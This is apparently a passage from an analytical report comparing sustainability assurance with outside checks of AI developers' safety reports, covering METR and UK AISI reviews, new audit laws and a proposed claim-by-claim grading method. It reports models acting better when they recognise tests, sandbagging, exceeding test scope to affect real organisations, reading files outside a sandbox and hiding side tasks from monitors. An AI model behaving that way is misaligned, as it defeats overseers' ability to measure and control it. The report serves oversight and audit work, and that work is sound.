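When a headline total combines figures with different levels of assurance, readers may assume that all of it has the highest level. They should be suspicious if the total has no stated level of its own, or if it appears under a reasonable assurance heading while Scope 3 has only limited assurance. In the manufacturer's case, 90 per cent of the total had only limited assurance. So far this seems to be more a risk than a documented practice, and none of these experiments asked readers what level they would attribute to such a total. The spillover results suggest that some would guess too high. The company can fairly reply that separate levels for the three scopes still give a careful reader more information than limited assurance on all of them would, but this only helps if it prints the scopes beside the total.

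### Choosing the wrong metrics for the higher level

A company can also buy reasonable assurance for figures that matter little and leave the important ones at the limited level. To spot this, a reader can check the figures at the higher level against the company's own list of important topics, and work out how much of each total they cover. At South32, the higher level covers Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which are a substantial part of the total (20.2 of 48.8 million tonnes, or 41 per cent).

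Companies have some incentive to get assurance for good news. In the experiment reported in *Willingness to invest and the assurance of corporate social responsibility reports*, 213 professional investors were more willing to invest when a third party had verified positive results. Sheldon and Jenkins likewise found that limited assurance made a report more believable only when the results were good. But their participants also rated a company with bad results less negatively as an investment when its figures had assurance (−0.27 with limited and −0.57 with reasonable assurance, against −1.41 without any, on a scale from −3 to +3). Hiding bad news from the practitioner is therefore not always the best strategy.

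Readers may also be harder to mislead than critics fear, since the students in Baier and colleagues' experiment gave almost no credit for assurance on the less important topics. But the researchers had told the students which topics were important, which readers of real reports often have to work out for themselves.

The main defence of mixing assurance levels is that a single level would in practice be limited assurance. Readers would then lose the stronger opinion on emissions and gain nothing on the other figures. Companies' voluntary choices support this, since limited assurance is far more common than reasonable assurance in both the worldwide survey and the New Zealand counts. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 10 per cent of large US companies that published a sustainability report chose reasonable assurance. A speaker at an IRBA webinar in November 2024 also put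 the limited share at about 80 per cent and argued that only regulation would move companies to the higher level. His figure may have come from the same worldwide survey, so it may not be separate evidence.

Full coverage with reasonable assurance also takes time. IFAC expects that, in many countries, assurance will at first cover only some topics, such as climate change.

The defence is weaker where the law sets the level, as in Australia, where whole reports are due to move to reasonable assurance. A rule requiring a single level could therefore mean reasonable assurance for everything, at a higher price. Without such a rule, companies could reach a single level by dropping the weaker figures from the engagement, which would be worse than limited assurance for someone who needs the Scope 3 figure.

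Mixing assurance levels also adds information only if readers use the distinction. The investors in Bhaskar and colleagues' study nearly agreed with the auditors about reasonable assurance, so a company that moves its emissions figure from limited to reasonable assurance probably brings readers' trust in that figure closer to what the work supports. If readers then also place more trust in the figures left at limited assurance, some of that benefit is lost, and nobody has yet measured how much.

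## What outsiders check in AI safety reports today

AI developers publish safety reports that describe a model's risks and the safeguards against them. Outsiders test some of the models and review some of the developers' reasoning. Parts of their work resemble assurance, but they don't describe it as limited or reasonable assurance, and they look at only some of the claims.

### What a safety report contains

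Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes two main kinds of safety report. A system card describes a model at its release and gives its test results. In a risk report, the company makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, opens with a summary by topic. Some of its statements are evaluation results, the measured outcomes of a defined test. For example, in one set of tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. Other statements are judgements that draw on many kinds of evidence. The clearest example is Anthropic's alignment conclusion, about whether the model pursues harmful aims of its own.

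| Topic | What Anthropic concluded about Opus 5.5 | Outside work the summary mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | It could help with known weapons but not with novel ones | None |
| AI research and development (R&D) | It is far from replacing Anthropic's own researchers | External tests, with findings "consistent with this determination" |
| Misalignment | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | None, but Anthropic refers to its August risk report |
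| Cyberattacks | It equals or beats two earlier models on every reported test, with no sign of novel offensive skills | None |
| Harmful requests in conversation | It is broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 | None |

A summary can omit outside work that appears in later chapters, so "none" here doesn't mean that there were no outside checks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations of its own alongside tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran on a simulated network.

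Getting from test results to a conclusion about risk can take a lot of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on an exercise in which teams used the model for demanding biology tasks. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most of these cards, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. An assurance practitioner would ask the same thing before taking on the work, because without an answer there are no criteria to check the decision against.

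The misalignment judgement is more elaborate. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, it consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with deliberately adversarial training
- the way Anthropic trained the models in question
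- the alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations

Anthropic rates the outcome as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, so much of the case's strength comes from combining them. Combining them helps only if they could fail separately. If models often recognise tests and behave better during them, the experience with earlier models and the new assessment could both be too favourable for the same reason. An outsider could confirm every number in the chapter without noticing this shared bias.

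The same report has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. That review may be useful, but Claude is Anthropic's product and is no more independent than the company's staff.

### Testing the model or reading the report

Outside testers usually use their own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if they can.

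In OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, outside tests cluster around certain topics. The card lists three outside testers for cyberattack skills: the security firm Irregular, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The card names no outside tester for the four evaluations listed under AI self-improvement.

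These checks all differ somewhat from what a practitioner does with an emissions figure. An institute that runs its own tests is taking the measurements itself, and ISSA 5000 doesn't cover engagements in which the practitioner does that. Rerunning the developer's test on the same model with the same settings, and comparing the scores, would be closer to recalculating Scope 2 emissions. Outsiders seem to do this less often. If they don't do it, a developer's score and an outsider's result can both be correct without either confirming the other.

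Other reviewers mainly read the developer's evidence and argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments this way. Such a review is closer to assurance because Anthropic makes a claim and METR checks whether the evidence supports it.

### What the reviewers concluded

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 could lead to a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a different claim, that neither Opus 4.6 nor weaker models would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the same topic for newer models. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 itself, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

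| Claim or question | Outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is very low | METR, March | Agreed, with reservations |
| Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D is very low | METR, May | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Catastrophic R&D risk from the models of 15 July is low | METR, November | Agreed |
| Whether those models had crossed the early-warning threshold for R&D | METR, November | Found it plausible that they had |
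| Whether Opus 4.6 is aligned | Apollo Research, February | Gave no formal assessment |

In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to reliably detect misbehaviour. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer who has to finish before release doesn't have.

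The problem of test awareness has since grown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated investigator reads signals inside the model and scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for several traits. For test awareness, a score of 6 or more means that the signals connect it to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much to discount the results.

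Apollo went further and gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Apollo's early tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. This is the closest these reports come to a disclaimer of conclusion, and it isn't evidence for or against the model. It does show that an outside tester can refuse to give a conclusion and that the developer will sometimes publish the refusal.

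METR's May review considers separately whether the claim is true and whether the developer has shown it to be true, two questions that a standard assurance conclusion would combine. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

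An assurance practitioner might have declined this engagement for lack of a reasonable basis for the claim, or asked for a better survey first. Readers learned more from METR's approach. They learned that the risk was probably very low and that Anthropic's way of measuring it was poor, which mattered for the next model.

The November review shows that measurement can matter most near a threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic judged AI R&D partly by whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development, and it found no sign of one. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The two measures may not be identical, but that range includes a doubling, so a small error could change the answer, as it could for the manufacturer's promise to stay below 405,000 tonnes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic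 should have treated the threshold as crossed for Mythos 5.2.

Readers of the September card learned only that external tests were "consistent" with Anthropic's judgement on AI R&D. By November, METR had used much more of Anthropic's private data and considered the threshold question open even for models from mid-July. Both statements can be true, since testing what one model can do provides different evidence from measuring how fast a whole company works. But "consistent with" is a weak phrase, and a developer that uses it should state what result would have been inconsistent.

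### When testers find something else

Outsiders sometimes find evidence about a claim they weren't testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

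UK AISI set out to measure skill and found evidence about alignment, much as a practitioner checking the manufacturer's Scope 1 emissions might notice the waste lorries. The follow-up was two accounts published together in October, one by Anthropic and an independent one by UK AISI.

The result also shows how little a single rate can support. Nine of 43 runs is 21 per cent, but if the runs were independent, the true rate for that set-up could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The rate applies only to a model with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Given an agreed definition of an unsanctioned action, a practitioner could check the count of nine from the transcripts. It is much harder to judge what the count implies about the risk of a catastrophe, and rerunning the exercise would not settle that.

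### Access and control over publication

METR worked from different material in different reviews, although the reviews all look alike from the outside. For the March review, it had an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and some other materials. For the November review, it had a private version of the risk report and "extensive other non-public data".

METR's review of the August report's misalignment section was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic refers to this section for its alignment conclusion on Opus 5.5, the most far-reaching claim in the September card. Opus 5.5 was released after the August report, so that claim rests on an argument METR reviewed for earlier models.

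METR does tell readers this at the top of the page, which is more helpful than the boilerplate in many limited assurance reports. But METR's wording alone doesn't indicate the level of assurance. It wrote "we agree" in March, May and November, whatever access it had. The IAASB's convention of positive and negative conclusions doesn't apply to these reviews, so a reader who knows the convention could easily take "we agree" for reasonable assurance.

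Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. For the misalignment review, it could redact any part or veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. The November terms are better for readers, who can learn when something important is missing. Under a veto, the public sees only the reviews that the developer allowed and can't tell whether it blocked others.

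Sustainability assurance can have this problem too. A company that buys voluntary assurance may be able to avoid publishing an unwelcome report, but it cannot rewrite the practitioner's conclusion.

METR handles corrections more openly than accounting firms, whose reports normally don't mention errors that the company fixed before the firm signed. In March and May, METR published a review of Anthropic's original document and another of the corrected version, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the first review. Readers could therefore see what errors the document had contained before anyone checked it.

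### Illinois and California

Illinois became the first American state to require an independent audit of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The audit rule applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

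The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor examines compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls for compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the auditor must evaluate whether the developer has "substantially complied", identify material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

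So the auditor checks compliance, and considers a safety report mainly as a document the law requires. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the duties, which include a published framework for assessing catastrophic risk, transparency reports before new models and summaries of risk assessments. An auditor could find that a developer had assessed misalignment risk, followed its framework and published the summary on time, without judging whether the risk is low.

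An annual audit would also struggle to keep up with individual models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the cards for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 followed within about ten weeks.

The Act requires the audit to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't name a level of assurance. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. Those audits give reasonable assurance, which is an argument for applying that level here. Accountants also can't give limited assurance on compliance with laws or on internal controls under the attestation standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. They could carry out agreed-upon procedures instead, but these end without a conclusion, and the Act requires one on substantial compliance.

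An auditor who isn't an accountant has no such constraint, and "best practices" for auditing an AI developer hardly exist yet. Two developers could therefore receive audits of very different depth under the same law. Critics raised a similar concern while the bill was in committee. CNHI reported that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Later amendments clarified who may do the audits and what they should include, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

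TechNet's objection is weaker for some duties than for others. Checking whether a developer published a transparency report before releasing a model is about as objective as checking an electricity bill. Whether internal controls are good enough is more open to dispute, though accountants have long given opinions on whether controls meet written objectives.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has no equivalent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Two bills introduced in California in 2025 deal mainly with who may check a developer and leave open how thorough the check should be. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify developers.

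### The White House accord

The federal commitment will produce auditors sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the government now calls "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says companies should have four layers of oversight, which are internal controls over their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

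The external auditor again examines the controls. A conclusion that a developer's monitoring works as intended would help readers of its safety report, but it would not be a conclusion on the report itself. Similarly, a company can have good controls over its emissions data and still publish a wrong figure.

As Infosecurity Magazine describes them, none of the four layers includes a level of assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different amounts of rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. One proposal for filling it is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

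The companies have since agreed dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December 2026, each company is to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor, and to publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees meet by then to check compliance.

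The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are also due to hire them a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. Those standards would be the obvious criteria for the audit, but a practitioner can't judge whether criteria are suitable until they are written.

The auditors may therefore begin with readiness work, helping the company see what it lacks. That would be sensible, but it usually isn't assurance, and it could compromise the later audit. Desai warns that a firm which helped design the controls is poorly placed to evaluate them. A developer should probably use different firms for the preparation and the audit, or at least keep the auditor out of designing the controls.

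### Products from the accounting profession

Accountants have begun to sell assurance related to AI. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the company's own certification for AI agents. Testers test the agents again every quarter.

SOC 2 is an established American report on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. It is an examination, so the accountant gives reasonable assurance. The separate certificate shows that an agent met AIUC's standard. A company buying an AI agent for its call centre may find the combination useful. But neither is a conclusion on a developer's safety report, and a clean SOC 2 opinion on who can access a company's servers has no bearing on whether its model sabotages research.

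The quarterly tests are still worth copying because an AI developer may change the model, its safeguards or how people use it soon after a test. An opinion on a year's emissions doesn't go out of date in this way, because the year is already over.

No AI safety report seems to carry a limited or reasonable assurance conclusion. One may exist privately, since companies often share reports on their controls only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. An accounting firm could use an existing standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), but it would need a developer willing to publish criteria for each claim, because a claim such as "the risk is low" doesn't include any.

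## How to grade an AI safety report claim by claim

No practitioner seems to have graded an AI safety report claim by claim, but the assurance standards suggest a procedure. The practitioner splits the report into individual claims and sorts them by kind. For each claim, they ask whether there are criteria for evaluating it, whether evidence is available and what a material misstatement would be, and then pick the highest level of assurance that the answers allow.

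### Splitting and sorting the claims

One passage in a system card often contains several claims. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Both are above 0.80, the mark at which Anthropic considers a score notable, and it treats them as support for the view that the model may be able to help with known biological weapons. A practitioner would find at least four claims in this:

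- Anthropic ran both tasks on a stated version of the model, with stated settings.
- The model scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- A score above 0.80 is a sign of a dangerous ability.
- The model may therefore be able to help someone make a known weapon.

The practitioner could use Anthropic's logs to confirm the settings and the scores, but not to determine whether 0.80 is the right mark. A single conclusion on the whole passage would therefore imply more support for that mark than the practitioner's work provided.

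Most claims in a safety report are of one of six kinds.

| Kind of claim | Criteria | Evidence | Example of a material misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test as described | Yes, if it published the model version, tools, prompts and number of attempts | Available from logs and code | The developer tested another version, or left out some runs |
| The score is correct | Yes, the scoring rules | Available by recalculating and rerunning | An error moves the score across a threshold |
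| The score shows that the model lacks a dangerous ability | Only if the developer stated what result would show the ability | Partial, because a more skilled tester might succeed | A capable attacker could bring out the ability |
| A safeguard works in the deployed product | Yes, if "works" has a stated meaning | Available for a stated period | One way of reaching the model lacks the safeguard |
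| The model is aligned | No agreed criteria | Partial, because the model may behave differently in tests | The model has harmful aims that the assessment missed |
| The overall risk is acceptable | None, because people differ on what risk to accept | Partial | One of the claims behind it is wrong |

Outside evaluators already narrow their claims like this. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed two stated claims: whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It said that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. Someone who read only Anthropic's phrase "consistent with this determination" in the model card could easily think that an outsider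 had checked the threshold.

### Criteria, evidence and material misstatements

Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISSA 5000, practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised body with a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. This gives them some help with emissions criteria. But AI developers mostly write their own safety criteria, so practitioners have to judge whether each one is suitable.

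For example, Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training. The score was in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people instead of real ones. These reasons are sensible, but a practitioner would ask whether Anthropic had written down its conditions for setting a result aside before it ran the test. If it hadn't, the range can't serve as a criterion, because Anthropic can decide afterwards whether it applies.

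Mowshowitz makes this complaint more bluntly, calling Anthropic's judgements on whether a slightly better model crosses a threshold "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are usually right. A practitioner couldn't sign even a correct conclusion on that basis.

The evidence a practitioner can gather depends mostly on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A practitioner therefore needs the developer's private records for both limited and reasonable assurance.

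A materiality threshold of 5 per cent makes little sense for a test score, because the same error can matter for one score and not for another. An error of 0.02 in the virology score of 0.81 would be material, because the true score could then be below 0.80. On a separate set of virology questions, the model scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221, so the same error would not be material to that comparison.

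It could affect a comparison between models, though. Anthropic had recently updated these questions to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59. The update therefore reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. A practitioner could accept that, but should then object if the developer cited a gap of 0.03 elsewhere as evidence that one model was safer.

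Omissions matter too. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text distinguishes "compliance criteria", which require a company to follow a list of requirements, from "fair presentation criteria", which may also require it to disclose things not on the list. Fair presentation would suit a safety report better, because a developer could satisfy a list by correctly reporting every required test and still mislead readers by omitting an alarming result from an extra one.

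### Checking the test and the score

For limited assurance on a test, the practitioner could read the test plan, question the staff who ran it, compare the settings in the logs with the published description and recalculate the score from the stored results. These checks would find many ordinary mistakes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5. The card had described a change in the grading of one test, BenchCAD, but the published scores came from runs without that change. Comparing the logs with the text would probably have revealed this before publication.

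Sometimes a close reading of the report is enough to grade a claim. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic introduces its main risk findings by saying that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of the model. Two pages later, it explains that several of the biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals lowered the final version's scores. Using the earlier version was reasonable, but the statement about all the evaluations needs correcting.

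For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also match the model file to the logs, check a sample of the grading by hand, and trace the records of computing jobs forward to the report to look for runs that the developer left out. Suppose a score varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best run, the published score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, but the logs of that run will look normal.

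The practitioner would also rerun a sample of the test questions. If a model answered 58 per cent of a large set of questions correctly, its score on a rerun of 100 random questions could differ by about 10 points either way by chance, at 95 per cent confidence. With 375 questions the margin falls to 5 points, and with 1,000 it falls to 3. The practitioner should therefore choose the sample size based on how large an error would be material.

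Reproducing a score isn't always enough. Anthropic found leaked answers in one of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It removed the leaks and reran the affected problems, and 8 of 11 remained correct. A rerun with the leaks still in place might have confirmed all 11. To catch a problem like this, the practitioner has to read some of the transcripts and see how the model reached its answers.

### Cryptographic proof and reporting standards

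Cryptography could replace some of this checking. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. It then runs the model on public test questions and computes a proof that a model with this fingerprint gave these answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, which the developer wants to keep secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine such proofs into a certificate for an overall score and applies the method to several real models.

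Producing such a proof takes far more computation than answering the question, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Special hardware that signs a record of which program it ran needs less computation, but the practitioner then has to trust the hardware. The developer can also send the practitioner a fingerprint of each log on the day of the test, which takes even less computation and lets the practitioner detect any later change to the log.

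A proof of the model's answers also has gaps. If the test gives the model a web browser or a simulated company network, the proof doesn't cover what happened there. A developer could also run the test five times and prove only the best run, unless it had to commit in advance to the model, the test and the number of runs. Even a perfect proof shows only that the score is genuine, not whether the test measures anything dangerous.

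Reporting standards address a different weakness. The claim that "the developer ran the test as described" means little if the description is vague. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed such a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. A practitioner could use it as criteria for whether the description is complete, but it would not settle what score should count as dangerous.

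### When a low score means that an ability is missing

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Anthropic describes elicitation for biology research as difficult and error-prone, even for experts with long experience of these models.

Anthropic's own results show why such claims are difficult to grade. It asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan a chemical or biological attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Those ratings may depend on the user as much as on the model. The experts also used a helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were worse in that version than in the final one, so the exercise may have understated what the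 final model can do.

For limited assurance, the practitioner could review how hard the developer tried by checking how much time and money the testers had, which tools they gave the model, and whether the transcripts contain refusals or simple technical failures that a better set-up would have avoided. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would need independent elicitation, in which a separate team tries to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model with its own methods. The developer would still make the claim, and the practitioner would use the result to check it, as with an independent estimate of an emissions figure, so the work wouldn't become a direct engagement.

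The practitioner's conclusion has to be limited to a stated amount of testing effort. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 consecutive failures. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A practitioner could sign "the model did not complete the task in 3,000 attempts with these tools", but should probably never sign "the model cannot do this".

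The claim also needs a decision rule. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2, because the model can't replace scarce specialists. In one exercise, however, teams of specialists and teams of generalists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic weighed this against other evidence, such as the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, and its conclusion may well be right. But Anthropic hadn't published how well the generalists would have to do for the threshold to count as crossed, so two careful practitioners could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

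### Whether a safeguard works in the product

The model a developer tests often differs slightly from the product people use. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional production safeguards. Such a result is useful information about the model, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

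For limited assurance on a safeguard, the practitioner could compare the configuration the developer tested with the one in use and send a sample of forbidden requests through an ordinary customer account. Reasonable assurance would also require attacks by an independent team, a complete list of the ways to reach the model, and tests of the controls that stop staff from switching the safeguard off or weakening it by accident.

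The list of access routes matters because attackers choose which route to use. If a filter covers 99 per cent of traffic but not a forgotten business account, anyone who finds that account can avoid the filter entirely. A materiality threshold set as a percentage of traffic would miss this gap.

The conclusion also needs to state when it stops applying. Anthropic described its strict filter settings for Opus 5.5 as temporary while it works on reducing false alarms. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a filter, the practitioner could name the version and state that the conclusion lapses when the developer replaces it.

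### Alignment conclusions

Alignment conclusions are the hardest claims to grade and among those readers care about most. A developer can state precisely how a model scored in an alignment test, but will find it much harder to state what would show that the model has no harmful aims of its own.

There is a serious case for giving limited assurance on these conclusions. Accountants already give assurance on information that involves a lot of judgement, such as a company's climate strategy. A practitioner could check the eight claims in Anthropic's August risk report. The rating can also change with evidence. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A practitioner giving limited assurance would have to follow up any sign that the conclusion was wrong, a duty that nobody outside the company has without an engagement.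 If practitioners refuse, developers will presumably keep publishing the same conclusions with less scrutiny.

The argument against giving even limited assurance starts with the rule that a lower level of assurance cannot make up for unsuitable criteria. A rating of "low" has no agreed meaning, and no published rule links it to a number of incidents. Anthropic's claims break the argument into parts, but several end in phrases such as "somewhat likely", which two practitioners could interpret differently.

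Evidence is also a problem because a model, unlike a fuel meter used to measure emissions, might behave differently when an auditor is watching. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A limited assurance conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" means little if the practitioner can't estimate how often a misaligned model would pass the same checks.

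Readers might also trust the conclusion more than they should. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, investors trusted limited assurance more than auditors did. Because a wrong conclusion about alignment could contribute to a catastrophe, limited assurance may not be meaningful for this claim even if the criteria improve.

Until criteria exist, the case is stronger for giving no assurance on the broad conclusion that a model is aligned, or that the risk from misalignment is low. The practitioner should leave such a claim out of the engagement from the start. A disclaimer of conclusion is for a claim that has criteria but turns out to lack enough evidence, so using one here would wrongly suggest that more work could have settled the claim.

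Usable criteria would probably include a definition of the harmful behaviour, a list of required tests, a rule for which results would change the conclusion, and a measured detection rate. To measure that rate, researchers could train some models to have hidden harmful aims and see how many the assessment catches. If it caught 18 out of 20, the estimated rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. Natural misalignment might be harder to find than planted misalignment, so a high detection rate would not prove that a real model is safe. It would still give practitioners something to check and help readers judge how much confidence to place in a clean result.

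Until then, a developer can narrow the claim to "we carried out the assessment and reported it as described". A practitioner could give limited assurance on that, and perhaps reasonable assurance if the records are good. The work would be much like that for any other test, but the practitioner would look especially for unwelcome findings that the developer had left out. For instance, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. A practitioner would search the monitoring records for similar cases that are missing from the card.

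The narrower claim can still matter. The same June correction to the Mythos 5 card fixed a mismatch in the alignment conclusion itself, where Anthropic had written "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Without the correction, someone comparing the summaries of the two cards would have missed the later rise in risk from "very low" to "low".

Marketing claims can be narrow too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, a set of thousands of simulated scenarios. A practitioner could check this by confirming that earlier models were given the same version of the audit, which matters because Anthropic had also broadened its alignment testing.

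Readers may mistake assurance on the process for assurance on the model, so the practitioner should add a plain sentence right after the opinion, such as "We give no conclusion on whether the model is aligned."

### Eight claims from one system card

The table applies the procedure to claims in the Mythos 5.1 card. It assumes that the practitioner has full access to Anthropic's records and finds no further errors. The assurance levels are judgements, and the draft wording is invented.

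| Claim in the card | Criteria | Evidence needed | Highest level available | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
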